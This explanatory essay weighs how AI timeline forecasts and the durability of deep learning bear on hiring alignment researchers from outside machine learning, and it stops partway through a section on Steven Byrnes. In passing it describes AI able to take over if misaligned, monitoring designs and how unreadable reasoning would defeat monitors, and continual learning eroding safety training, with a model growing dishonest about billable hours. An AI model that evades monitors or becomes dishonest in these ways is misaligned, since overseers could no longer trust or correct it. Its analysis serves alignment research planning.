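# How AI timelines and the durability of deep learning affect the case for hiring alignment researchers from other disciplines

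## The staffing question and the two beliefs behind it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers trained in machine learning, the field that produced today's chatbots and AI agents. Others came from physics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy. Anyone who funds alignment research therefore has to decide what mix of backgrounds to support.

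A programme director with ten posts to fill could give them all to people who already build and study large neural networks. Or she could reserve a few for, say, a complexity theorist and an economist who have never trained a large model, hoping that they see something the others have missed. Funders do face this choice. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, announced the first grants from its £27 million Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and 60 awards, spread across mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

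According to a common argument, the director's answer depends on two beliefs, one about how soon AI will transform the world and the other about whether developers will build that AI with current methods.

### The terms and the simple argument

A machine-learning specialist is a researcher trained mainly in building, training and experimenting on neural networks. An outside researcher is trained mainly in another discipline, whatever they study now, so a physicist who has spent five years probing language models still counts as one.

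A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about when there will be AI that changes civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters ask when AI will be able to do all remote work, or all AI research, so their dates are not comparable with Ord's.

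The director needs a deadline, the date by which alignment work must produce results to matter. It may fall later than well-known milestones such as the full automation of AI research. Multiplier's *Timelines to what* (2026), from the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, proposes planning around when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Based on forecasts from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it gives AI research about an even chance of being fully automated by March 2031, but places about 40% of the decisions, weighted by importance, after 2036. The deadline may also fall earlier. If economies come to depend on AI systems that nobody knows how to correct, it could be too late to change course years before any AI holds political power.

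The paradigm is the set of methods behind the leading AI systems. Developers currently train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, then train them further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes developers will reach advanced AI by extending these methods. A paradigm shift is a change in methods large enough that much alignment work on earlier systems no longer applies.

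Many new methods would not meet that last definition. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points out that people who say AI needs a new paradigm disagree about how much of the old one would have to be replaced. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first human-level systems may still use deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) but will not be language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, expects them to combine deep learning with something else. A tool for inspecting the inside of any neural network might remain useful if LeCun is right but be only partly useful if Marcus is.

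The director should hire machine-learning specialists if she believes that the deadline is near and the paradigm is stable. A near deadline leaves no time for an economist to learn the field, and under a stable paradigm the people who know current systems best are the ones whose findings will apply. If she believes instead that the deadline is far off and the paradigm will probably shift, she should spread the posts across disciplines, because newcomers have time to learn, slow ideas have time to mature, expertise in today's networks may become obsolete, and nobody can say in advance which discipline will matter most.

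"Short" and "long" timelines have to be defined relative to the work, because the everyday meaning of the words has changed. Ord, drawing on the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant ten to 20 years, which many people with long timelines now expect. For staffing, a timeline is short if the deadline will probably arrive before a newcomer could contribute much.

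### Four combinations

The simple argument treats a belief about AI timelines and a belief about the durability of deep learning as one belief. The two can be combined in four ways, and the argument gives a clear answer for only two of them.

| | Stable paradigm | Shifting paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Machine-learning specialists | Unclear: current expertise may expire, but newcomers may be too late |
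| Long timeline | Unclear: newcomers have time to learn, but specialists' knowledge keeps its value | Posts spread across disciplines |

People have a decent reason to treat the two beliefs as one, since more time allows more change. Forethought expects that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the main technologies would resemble today's. By 2035 it expects major changes in the core of AI, and its essay notes that language models of the present kind did not exist nine years ago. New methods also need time to spread. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, appeared in 2012, seven years before GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters.

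A less respectable reason is that people may assume current methods will last without examining the assumption. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and doom 1* (2025), estimates that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think of language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them would agree, if asked directly, that the methods might change, but then answer every other question about the future as if they won't. Byrnes disagrees with these people and is guessing at how they think, so his percentage deserves little weight. But a director who has never written down a probability for a paradigm shift may well be assuming one close to zero.

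Astral Codex Ten argues that a shift could come soon, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the median time something will continue to last is about equal to its current age. In its usual form, the rule gives something *n* years old an *n*/(*n* + *s*) chance of lasting *s* more years, so the chance that it ends within *n*/3 years is one in four. The transformer, the network design behind language models, is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. The post adds that AI companies already own the computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

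One reader of *Foom and doom 1* takes the opposite view, arguing that people have very short timelines only because language models have succeeded. If language models stall, the reader sees no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. This is a fair challenge to anyone who gives up on language models but keeps a short timeline. Still, it is possible that language models will stall and timelines will be short anyway, and a rule of thumb puts the chance at one in four, which is high enough to plan for.

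The staffing advice for this case is unclear because the specialists' results may not apply to the new systems, and the outside researchers may have produced nothing by the time those systems arrive. The choice depends largely on how much warning there would be. Byrnes thinks that once a new, brain-like method does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. A critic replying to *Foom and doom 1* expects weaker versions to come first, probably in combination with language models, and the transition to last perhaps six months to a few years. If Byrnes is right, the director cannot wait for the shift and then rehire. If the critic is right, she might be able to, but she would mostly have to hire people who can already do alignment research, since a year or two is not long for someone changing fields.

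The opposite case, in which the paradigm stays stable for decades, gets less attention. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with roughly a 30% chance of it within ten. He estimates that the world's wage bill for remote work is about $20 trillion a year. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would match that in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate, but he expects the growth to slow. He also expects AI to need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces, and estimates that data centres could reach that total in about 20 years. Neither development requires a new learning method, so neural networks could remain the dominant approach while computing capacity and demand grow.

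A director who accepted Erdil's view would have time to train newcomers but no obvious need to. A comment on *Broad Timelines* at the Effective Altruism Forum gives her another reason to favour specialists. The commenter expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones, and less well the other way round.

Even here, there is a case for breadth that depends on neither belief. In *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Edmund Lau and colleagues write up a talk that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gave in October 2025. They estimate that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. They argue that because so few approaches have been tried, a new one may be more likely to transform the problem than it would be in a mature field. Their precedent is public-key cryptography, which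 rests on a small number of ideas, chiefly that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. They concede that there is a real chance none of the new approaches will work. If the argument is right, it gives the director some reason to hire from outside machine learning.

The simple argument seems safest when timelines are long and the paradigm shifts. Even then, Multiplier warns that researchers working on longer timelines have to guess how AI will be developed, and that this may be quite unlike the present. Spreading the posts protects the director against betting on one wrong guess, but doesn't make any of the guesses better.

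### Studying systems that do not exist yet

Alignment research involves this sort of guesswork because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers cannot test a superhuman AI now the way they can test a drug on patients. Nora Ammann, whom The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI* introduces as a co-founder of the research initiative PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), calls this difficulty "epistemic access".

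The problem shrinks as AI advances. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best systems already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He sets the bar higher but thinks the point is debatable. But a system that could take over from humanity is still not available to study, so researchers have to learn about it from something else. Ammann pictures a space of all possible intelligent behaviour, most of it unexplored, and describes three strategies for mapping it.

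She calls one of them tinkering, in which researchers experiment on current machine-learning systems, watch how they fail, and hope that some of what they learn will hold for more advanced ones. Most of the skills come from machine learning, but some come from other fields. For example, Lau and colleagues list a method for looking inside networks that borrows renormalisation, a physics technique for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales.

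The weak point is the hope that findings about current models will carry over to AGI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* compares language models with the hand-written opponents in shooting games of the 2000s. Studying those opponents would not show how a language model works, and studying language models likewise may not show how an AGI thinks. The strength of this argument depends on which paradigm produces AGI. A game bot and a language model have almost no methods in common, but an AGI that grew out of language models would share many with them, and even a fairly new kind of AI would probably reuse some current techniques.

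Idealisation starts instead from theories of perfect reasoning. A researcher might take decision theory, the study of rational choice, work out how an ideal agent would behave in the limit, and ask what would make such an agent safe. This draws on mathematics, philosophy, theoretical computer science and economics. Because the results do not refer to any particular kind of network, they may still hold if methods change, but they are hard to check against anything real. Lau and colleagues still want more of this simplification, though they admit that a complexity theorist's model of machine learning may capture which problems are tractable without explaining why training works in practice.

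Ammann's own initiative pursues the remaining strategy, learning from "intelligence-in-the-wild", which draws on neuroscience, biology and the social sciences to study brains, evolution, markets and societies. The best-known example in alignment comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced humans who pursue many other goals, so a training process might likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from the ones it was trained on. The strategy assumes that intelligent behaviour follows principles that apply at least partly across very different systems. Ammann thinks an analogy can suggest a hypothesis or show where to look, but that experiment or formal theory eventually has to back it up.

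If another paradigm replaces deep learning, tinkering is the kind of alignment research that could lose the most value. That risk alone is not quite enough reason for a director who expects such a shift to hire fewer machine-learning specialists.

### Discipline, approach and time to pay off

A researcher's discipline, their approach, and how long their work needs before it is useful are different things, but the simple argument conflates them. Its recommendation about discipline rests on claims about approach and time, namely that experiments on current models may become obsolete and that slow work may come too late.

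The layout of research agendas makes it easy to move from claims about disciplines to claims about individual researchers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives the order as information theory and cryptography first, then economics, learning theory and cognitive science, with experiments later. This order is a reasonable guide to where each discipline tends to work, but a much weaker guide to individuals.

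UK AISI, for example, gave a grant to Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and Surya Ganguli. They are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test at meaningful scale whether this can be used to steer training towards aligned solutions. The project applies physics to neural networks, so a shift away from them would hurt it as much as any specialist's work.

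Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, set it up to develop a design he calls "Scientist AI". One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. So a machine-learning specialist is leading a project that explores an alternative to how most developers now build AI. Byrnes doesn't fit the pattern either. According to Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he did a doctorate and a postdoc in physics. He now works on the safety of brain-like AI.

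The time research takes to produce results varies just as much within a discipline. Forethought lists foundational research, new research fields and doctorates among the efforts that produce results only after some years, and a machine-learning specialist can spend a decade on a theory of why networks generalise. A researcher from another discipline can be useful sooner. Lau and colleagues point out that people still spot-check the data and outputs of AI systems even where developers have automated most of the feedback, and that these checks let in human biases. A cognitive scientist could start on that problem now, without needing a new paradigm or long timelines.

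The director's timeline limits how long a project can take, and her view of the paradigm affects which approaches are likely to stay useful. A researcher's discipline matters because it influences what they can do and how long they need to get started. An outside researcher who must first learn to run experiments on large models is at a disadvantage compared with a specialist, while one who brings a ready-made theory may be at hardly any. The record of fellowships for outside researchers gives some idea of how large the disadvantage is, and any calculation of how to divide the ten posts is guesswork without an estimate of it.

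## Turning a timeline into probabilities

Before the director can judge whether a newcomer would be useful in time, she has to estimate how much time there is. A single date such as 2030 is not enough, because it does not specify what will happen then, how likely it is to happen that year, or whether her researchers could do more good if it happened sooner or later.

### Choosing the event

Forecasters mostly give dates for one of three events: AI fully automates AI research, AI becomes able to replace most workers, or AI becomes able to take over from humanity if it is misaligned. Their forecasts for these events can be decades apart.

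*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced so far since then that neither date is much use now, but the 69-year gap is still informative. Part of it reflects the difference between what AI can do and what employers will hand over to it. Part may come from the wording of the questions, since framing alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

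More recent forecasts put the events closer together. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gives a median of early 2031 for when a leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He then applies the same test to everything needed to win wars and to maintain and improve AI's own supply chain, including mining, manufacturing and chip design, and gives a median of late 2034. This second milestone comes close to describing an AI that could take over. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, had medians of early 2030 and mid 2032 for similar milestones, though hers left out war.

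Subtracting the median date for one event from the median date for a later one usually overstates the wait between them. Suppose that each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for the first step is one year, but the median for finishing both is 11 years, because there is only a 36% chance of finishing both within two years. The two medians are ten years apart even though the second step will probably take one year. Greenblatt's medians for automated AI research and for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the wait to be around 1.75 years if the research milestone comes before 2035, and shorter the earlier it comes.

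People also disagree about the order of events. Toby Ord's threshold for transformative AI combines the ability to take over, mass unemployability and a doubling of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his Forethought essay thinks the ability to take over could plausibly come years after the other two, because robots and language models might do most paid work while still thinking worse than people in some ways. Another replies that AI this capable would speed up conceptual work on algorithms a hundredfold, so that ten years of ideas would take about five weeks, and a month of retraining would then produce something wildly superhuman. In early 2025 Greenblatt expected a fairly short sequence, starting when AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive. He thought AI would be able to do virtually all remote work about 18 months after that point, and that takeover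 would become very plausible about two years after it.

The natural deadline for alignment work is when AI becomes able to take over, because work that pays off after that may be too late to help. Ord accepts that this threshold is vague. If he used a more precise threshold, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, he would also have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for alignment.

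There is a serious case for using the automation of AI research instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, alignment work has to produce results before companies hand their research over to AI, which might happen years before any AI could seize power. The director could first set her deadline at the point when an AI could seize power, then repeat the exercise with the automation of AI research and see whether her staffing plan changes. The date when AI replaces workers is less useful to her because it depends so much on how quickly employers adopt AI.

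### Spreading the probability over time

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree about when these events will happen, the right response is a broad distribution. To justify a narrow one, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of the informed people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

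Even people known for short timelines have broad distributions. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated the probability this implied for each US presidential term: 28% for the current one, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and the remaining 24% spread over later terms.

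Most of these distributions have an early peak and a long tail to the right, so two people can hold the same view and still sound as if they disagree. Ord believes both that the world could change within a few years and that it will probably take 10 or 20. Someone worried about AI risk might stress the first point, while someone more conservative might stress the second.

To build her own distribution, the director could average several experts' probabilities for each period. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to combine the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023, although Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. The periods only need to be as short as the time between her decisions, so monthly probabilities will not help if she reviews her posts every two years.

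A director could still misuse these probabilities by planning around a single year. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he also gave a 10% chance that the AI he was forecasting would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. If she planned only for 2030, she might have nothing ready if it arrived in 2027, and she might turn down a project that would have produced useful results in 2035.

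She might also pick whichever date suits her. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that credible too. In hiring, a director who already wants to recruit physicists could easily find a respected forecaster with long timelines, and one who wants only machine-learning engineers could find one with short timelines.

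Waiting for certainty is no better. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us and only the bluntest responses are available. The director can instead decide in advance what would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. AI had arguably met the software condition by the spring of 2026, at least for work that is easy to check. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes AI agents doing what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects, after he spent an hour or two writing guidance.

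### Newer forecasts

Kokotajlo's distribution is already out of date. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, after only three months. (Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. The late ends of their intervals were about 40 years apart, even though they work together and use the same forecasting model.

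A larger change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main estimate, which is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take a huge increase in research labour. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the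 square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough guess for the boost today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra did not work on the METR investigation and has not seen the unredacted report.

Largely because of METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given only a 28% chance of reaching that milestone by January 2029.

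The evidence for so large a change is rather thin. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven acceleration that they now infer. That recent failure is a reason to take faster progress seriously, but also a reason not to trust the model's new dates too much. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which the director cannot take for granted.

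Ord's median was still 2038 in July, before METR's report. He points out that the biggest recent gains have been in areas like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers during training, and that nobody knows how many other abilities AI still has to master. METR's findings do little to resolve this uncertainty, because they also come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

The director can combine these forecasts by weighting them. Suppose she gives half her weight to a 50% chance before 2028, the middle of the November range, and half to Ord's distribution, which puts about 10% on the period up to early 2029. Her probability of a deadline by early 2029 is then at least 30%. If she gives the November forecasts only a quarter of the weight, it is at least 20%. These figures are rough because the forecasts concern slightly different events. Even so, she should plan seriously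 for a deadline by early 2029 while expecting that it will probably come later.

### Weighting by leverage

To divide effort between timelines, the director has to consider both the probability of each one and its leverage, which is how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome if that timeline turns out to be true. A 30% chance of an early deadline therefore does not mean that 30% of the effort should go into preparing for one. To find the weight of each period, she multiplies its probability by its leverage and divides by the sum of these products for all periods.

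Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does now, and one of today's leading US companies is very likely the first to automate AI research. By 2035, other companies may have overtaken them, perhaps after a slump when current methods reached their limits. By 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States.

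In the note, the value of work against AI takeover is how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power anyway, or if a war or an engineered pandemic wrecks civilisation. Many people consider only how much they can reduce the risk.

Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding such failures. For the 2027 scenario, one put the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power at 76%, of avoiding other catastrophes at 97%, of empowering people with good enough values at 57%, and of those people then reaching and carrying out good conclusions at 50%. Multiplying these gives the future a value of 0.21, where 1 would mean near-certain success. The same researcher's value for 2035 was 0.27, which is 29% higher. The other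 researcher's values were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the increase was larger, at 54%. The note bases its estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones on these two increases. Both researchers rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then.

So a researcher should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by roughly 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field and can start immediately could do this, because short timelines leave little time to train anyone else. For funders, it favours scenarios closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, whereas more time allows new organisations to grow and new researchers to train. The effective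 altruism community has also historically grown by 10–25% a year, which over eight years would multiply its money and staff by between two and six. But governments and others will probably be doing more by 2035, so the best opportunities may have gone.

The director is a funder, but she is paying for people's time. The argument for direct workers therefore applies to any candidate who could start useful work next month, whether they trained in machine learning or economics. A candidate who would need two years to learn the field could contribute very little in the 2027 scenario, so most of their value would come from later scenarios.

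The estimates are fragile. The researchers call several inputs "illegible guesses" and admit that on another day they might have rated the future highest on short timelines. Multiplying the two quantities is more useful as a method than the resulting figure of 30–50%, but the figure helps show how much a given advantage matters. If a researcher could reduce takeover risk twice as much with a 2027 deadline as with a 2035 one, their leverage would be about 1.3 to 1.55 times as high with the earlier deadline.

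The table below shows the share of total weight on an early deadline for different probabilities and levels of leverage, with all later dates treated as equal.

| Chance of an early deadline | Equal leverage | 1.5 times the leverage | 3 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord, by early 2029) | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 28% (Kokotajlo in March 2026, by January 2029) | 28% | 37% | 54% |
| 50% (middle of the November 2026 range, before 2028) | 50% | 60% | 75% |

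If early work has 1.5 times the leverage of later work, the weight rises by four to ten percentage points. Ord's forecast and the November forecasts differ by 40 points, so the director's choice of forecast matters more unless she thinks early work has several times the leverage.

### The dispute over focusing on short timelines

Greenblatt thinks early work has more leverage. Commenting on Ord's Forethought essay, he agrees that timeline distributions should be broad but argues that most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines anyway. He reasons that fewer people are working on them now and that it is easier to design something for a world that has changed less. He also thinks short timelines are riskier, which leaves more risk to remove, and that people reason better about concrete, nearby problems. He gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully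 automated within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. He is the commenter mentioned earlier who expects short-timeline work to transfer better than work aimed at a late deadline.

Greenblatt and Ord are forecasting different events, so they disagree less than their numbers suggest. Ord also wants society to hedge against early arrival, and thinks governments do far too little of it. In the Forethought essay, he worries instead about people who already work on AI risk. They hedge heavily, and he suspects that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival. He admits he can't be sure, since nobody has a full picture of the field's work. But he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and thinks the community probably underrates projects that need five years or more.

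Both could be right about a single post. Greenblatt's argument that few people work on short timelines weakens as more people follow his advice. If nearly all other funders are preparing for 2028, a director has a good reason to use some of her posts for later dates, even if she agrees with his probabilities. The reverse holds if they are mostly backing decade-long theory. So besides a timeline, she needs to know what other funders are paying for.

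The claim about transfer is harder to settle. Forethought partly agrees with Greenblatt that a research community formed around short-timeline problems can move on to others if there is more time. But it adds that some work for long timelines suffers if it is delayed. A new field that nobody starts until 2030 will have had five years to grow by 2035 instead of nine. One commenter also doubts that short-timeline work does little harm if timelines are long, arguing that AI companies have used the prospect of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward.

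For the director, transfer also depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. Ord advises people planning for later dates to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world.

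## Judging how long the deep-learning paradigm will last

How much of today's alignment work will still be useful at a later deadline depends on how different AI is by then. Developers could replace some parts of their methods and keep others, so a yes-or-no answer about whether deep learning will last isn't enough to judge this. The director can consider three degrees of change: the same methods at a larger scale, new architectures or training methods within deep learning, and AI that isn't based on deep learning.

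### What survives each grade of change

If developers simply scale up what they do now, alignment researchers keep nearly all of their skills and most of their results. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes a plan for monitoring AI in which a classifier that takes little compute screens a model's outputs and passes only the most suspicious ones to a slower, more careful check. A larger model might need a new classifier, but the design would still make sense. The weak point is the careful check, which gets harder as models overtake the people supervising them, so findings about models that humans can supervise may not hold for more capable ones.

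New methods within deep learning could do more damage. Companies usually stop adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Many researchers want models that keep learning while people use them, which they call continual learning. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) criticize their field for treating this mostly as a problem of managing context and preventing forgetting. They argue that the point is for a model to become more competent as the world changes. Early versions exist; for example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained one of its models on users' sessions as often as every five hours.

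Many alignment methods assume that the model doesn't change, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a model that learns during deployment is, by its sixth month of use, no longer the model that evaluators tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series by Rohan Subramani and others, adds that safety training currently comes after the training that makes a model capable. If learning continues after release, later experience can undo the safety training. For example, a model rewarded for billable hours might become less honest about its time. Removing dangerous material from the training data would also be less effective, since the model could learn it later.

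Some researchers catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Their monitors would stop working if future models reasoned and stored memories in a form that nobody can read. The researchers would still know how to build and attack monitors, so their skills would last longer than their results. Other results would be more durable. In the series, Subramani is cautiously optimistic about character training, which tries to give a model stable good values, and suggests that a company could repeat a little of it every day. Subramani also favours memories written in plain text, because a filter could then check what a model has retained.

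Future AI might instead be built on a completely different basis, such as an algorithm modelled on the brain, a system that hardly learns from data, or a simulation of a particular human brain. Most findings about language models would then be of little use. Even character training might fail. Forethought notes that current models absorb a deep understanding of human values from human text, which makes it fairly easy to train them to act on those values. An AI that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games would have much less of that understanding for trainers to build on. Results that don't depend on neural networks are the most likely to remain useful. For example, a proof that a judge with limited time can check the arguments of a stronger system would apply to any system that met its assumptions.

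### The case for planning on continuity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first argued in 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, that "prosaic" AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He used the word for AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% and thought that was high enough to justify the focus.

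Part of his argument was that researchers could start straight away, because the alignment proposals of the time barely depended on the details of future systems. He also put an upper limit on how much productivity researchers could lose by not knowing those details. If the right approach depends entirely on one unknown detail, and researchers put all their effort into the likeliest possibility, which has probability *p*, then on average a share *p* of their effort is useful. If they had known the detail in advance, all of it would have been useful, so they would have been at most 1/*p* times as productive. When the likeliest possibility has a 50% chance, knowing would at most double their productivity. With ten equally likely possibilities, the limit is a factor of ten, which is much less reassuring.

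Christiano also thought that whatever AI people eventually built would probably share many techniques with prosaic AI, and so share many of its problems. He thought powerful AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Some researchers replied that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. He answered that nobody had come close to showing this, and that if it were true, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

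His argument has held up well because developers still find it much easier to reward what they can measure than what people want, which was the problem that worried him. He was slightly wrong about the technology. He expected developers to train such systems mainly by reinforcement learning, as they did for games, but the leading systems became language models, which learned from human text first, with reinforcement learning added later.

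Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper is unusual in stating the same assumption openly and explaining what would refute it. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. They assume this will remain the dominant way to improve AI for the foreseeable future. They say they would be wrong if progress slowed drastically before AI became dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

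Shah and colleagues first cite past growth as evidence against a slowdown. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or the capacity to sequence human genomes grew at its peak (3.3-fold). Meanwhile, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. To judge whether this growth can continue until 2030, Shah and colleagues rely on an analysis of what might prevent a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The analysis considered limits on electricity, chips, data and the minimum time it takes to pass information through a network, and concluded that none of them would make such a run impossible by 2030.

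The argument against expecting a new paradigm is mostly about incentives. Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres for current methods, and universities have trained people to use them. While those methods keep improving, a rival looks risky and slow to pay off, and switching could leave expensive equipment idle. Shah and colleagues add that they know of no alternative, mature or otherwise, that comes close to competing. But they also note that a cheaper method becomes more attractive as training gets more expensive.

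This is decent evidence that current methods will keep working for a few years, but weaker evidence that nothing will replace them. Shah and colleagues accept this, calling their last point indecisive and noting that history is full of paradigm shifts. They expect the paradigm to last beyond 2030, but their detailed case stops there, so a director planning for 2035 cannot rely on it with the same confidence.

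The definition is also very broad. DeepMind's examples of rivals that would break the assumption are uploaded human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. A brain-like learning algorithm might count as a continuation, and continual learning almost certainly would. Yet the paper sets aside the risk that a model's goals will drift as it learns during use, on the grounds that current systems are much too weak at this kind of learning and might need a significant change of architecture to improve. So part of DeepMind's plan could become inadequate even if the paradigm continued by DeepMind's definition.

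If progress in deep learning stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also shrinks. If a new paradigm takes over, Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and that they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach. The director therefore has much more reason to hedge against a new paradigm than against a stall.

### The case for expecting a shift

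Steven Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that they will never be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so he reasons that some algorithm can too. He thinks the algorithm is mostly in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out more or less random. The algorithm has to be simple enough for a rather small genome to specify, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to its design.

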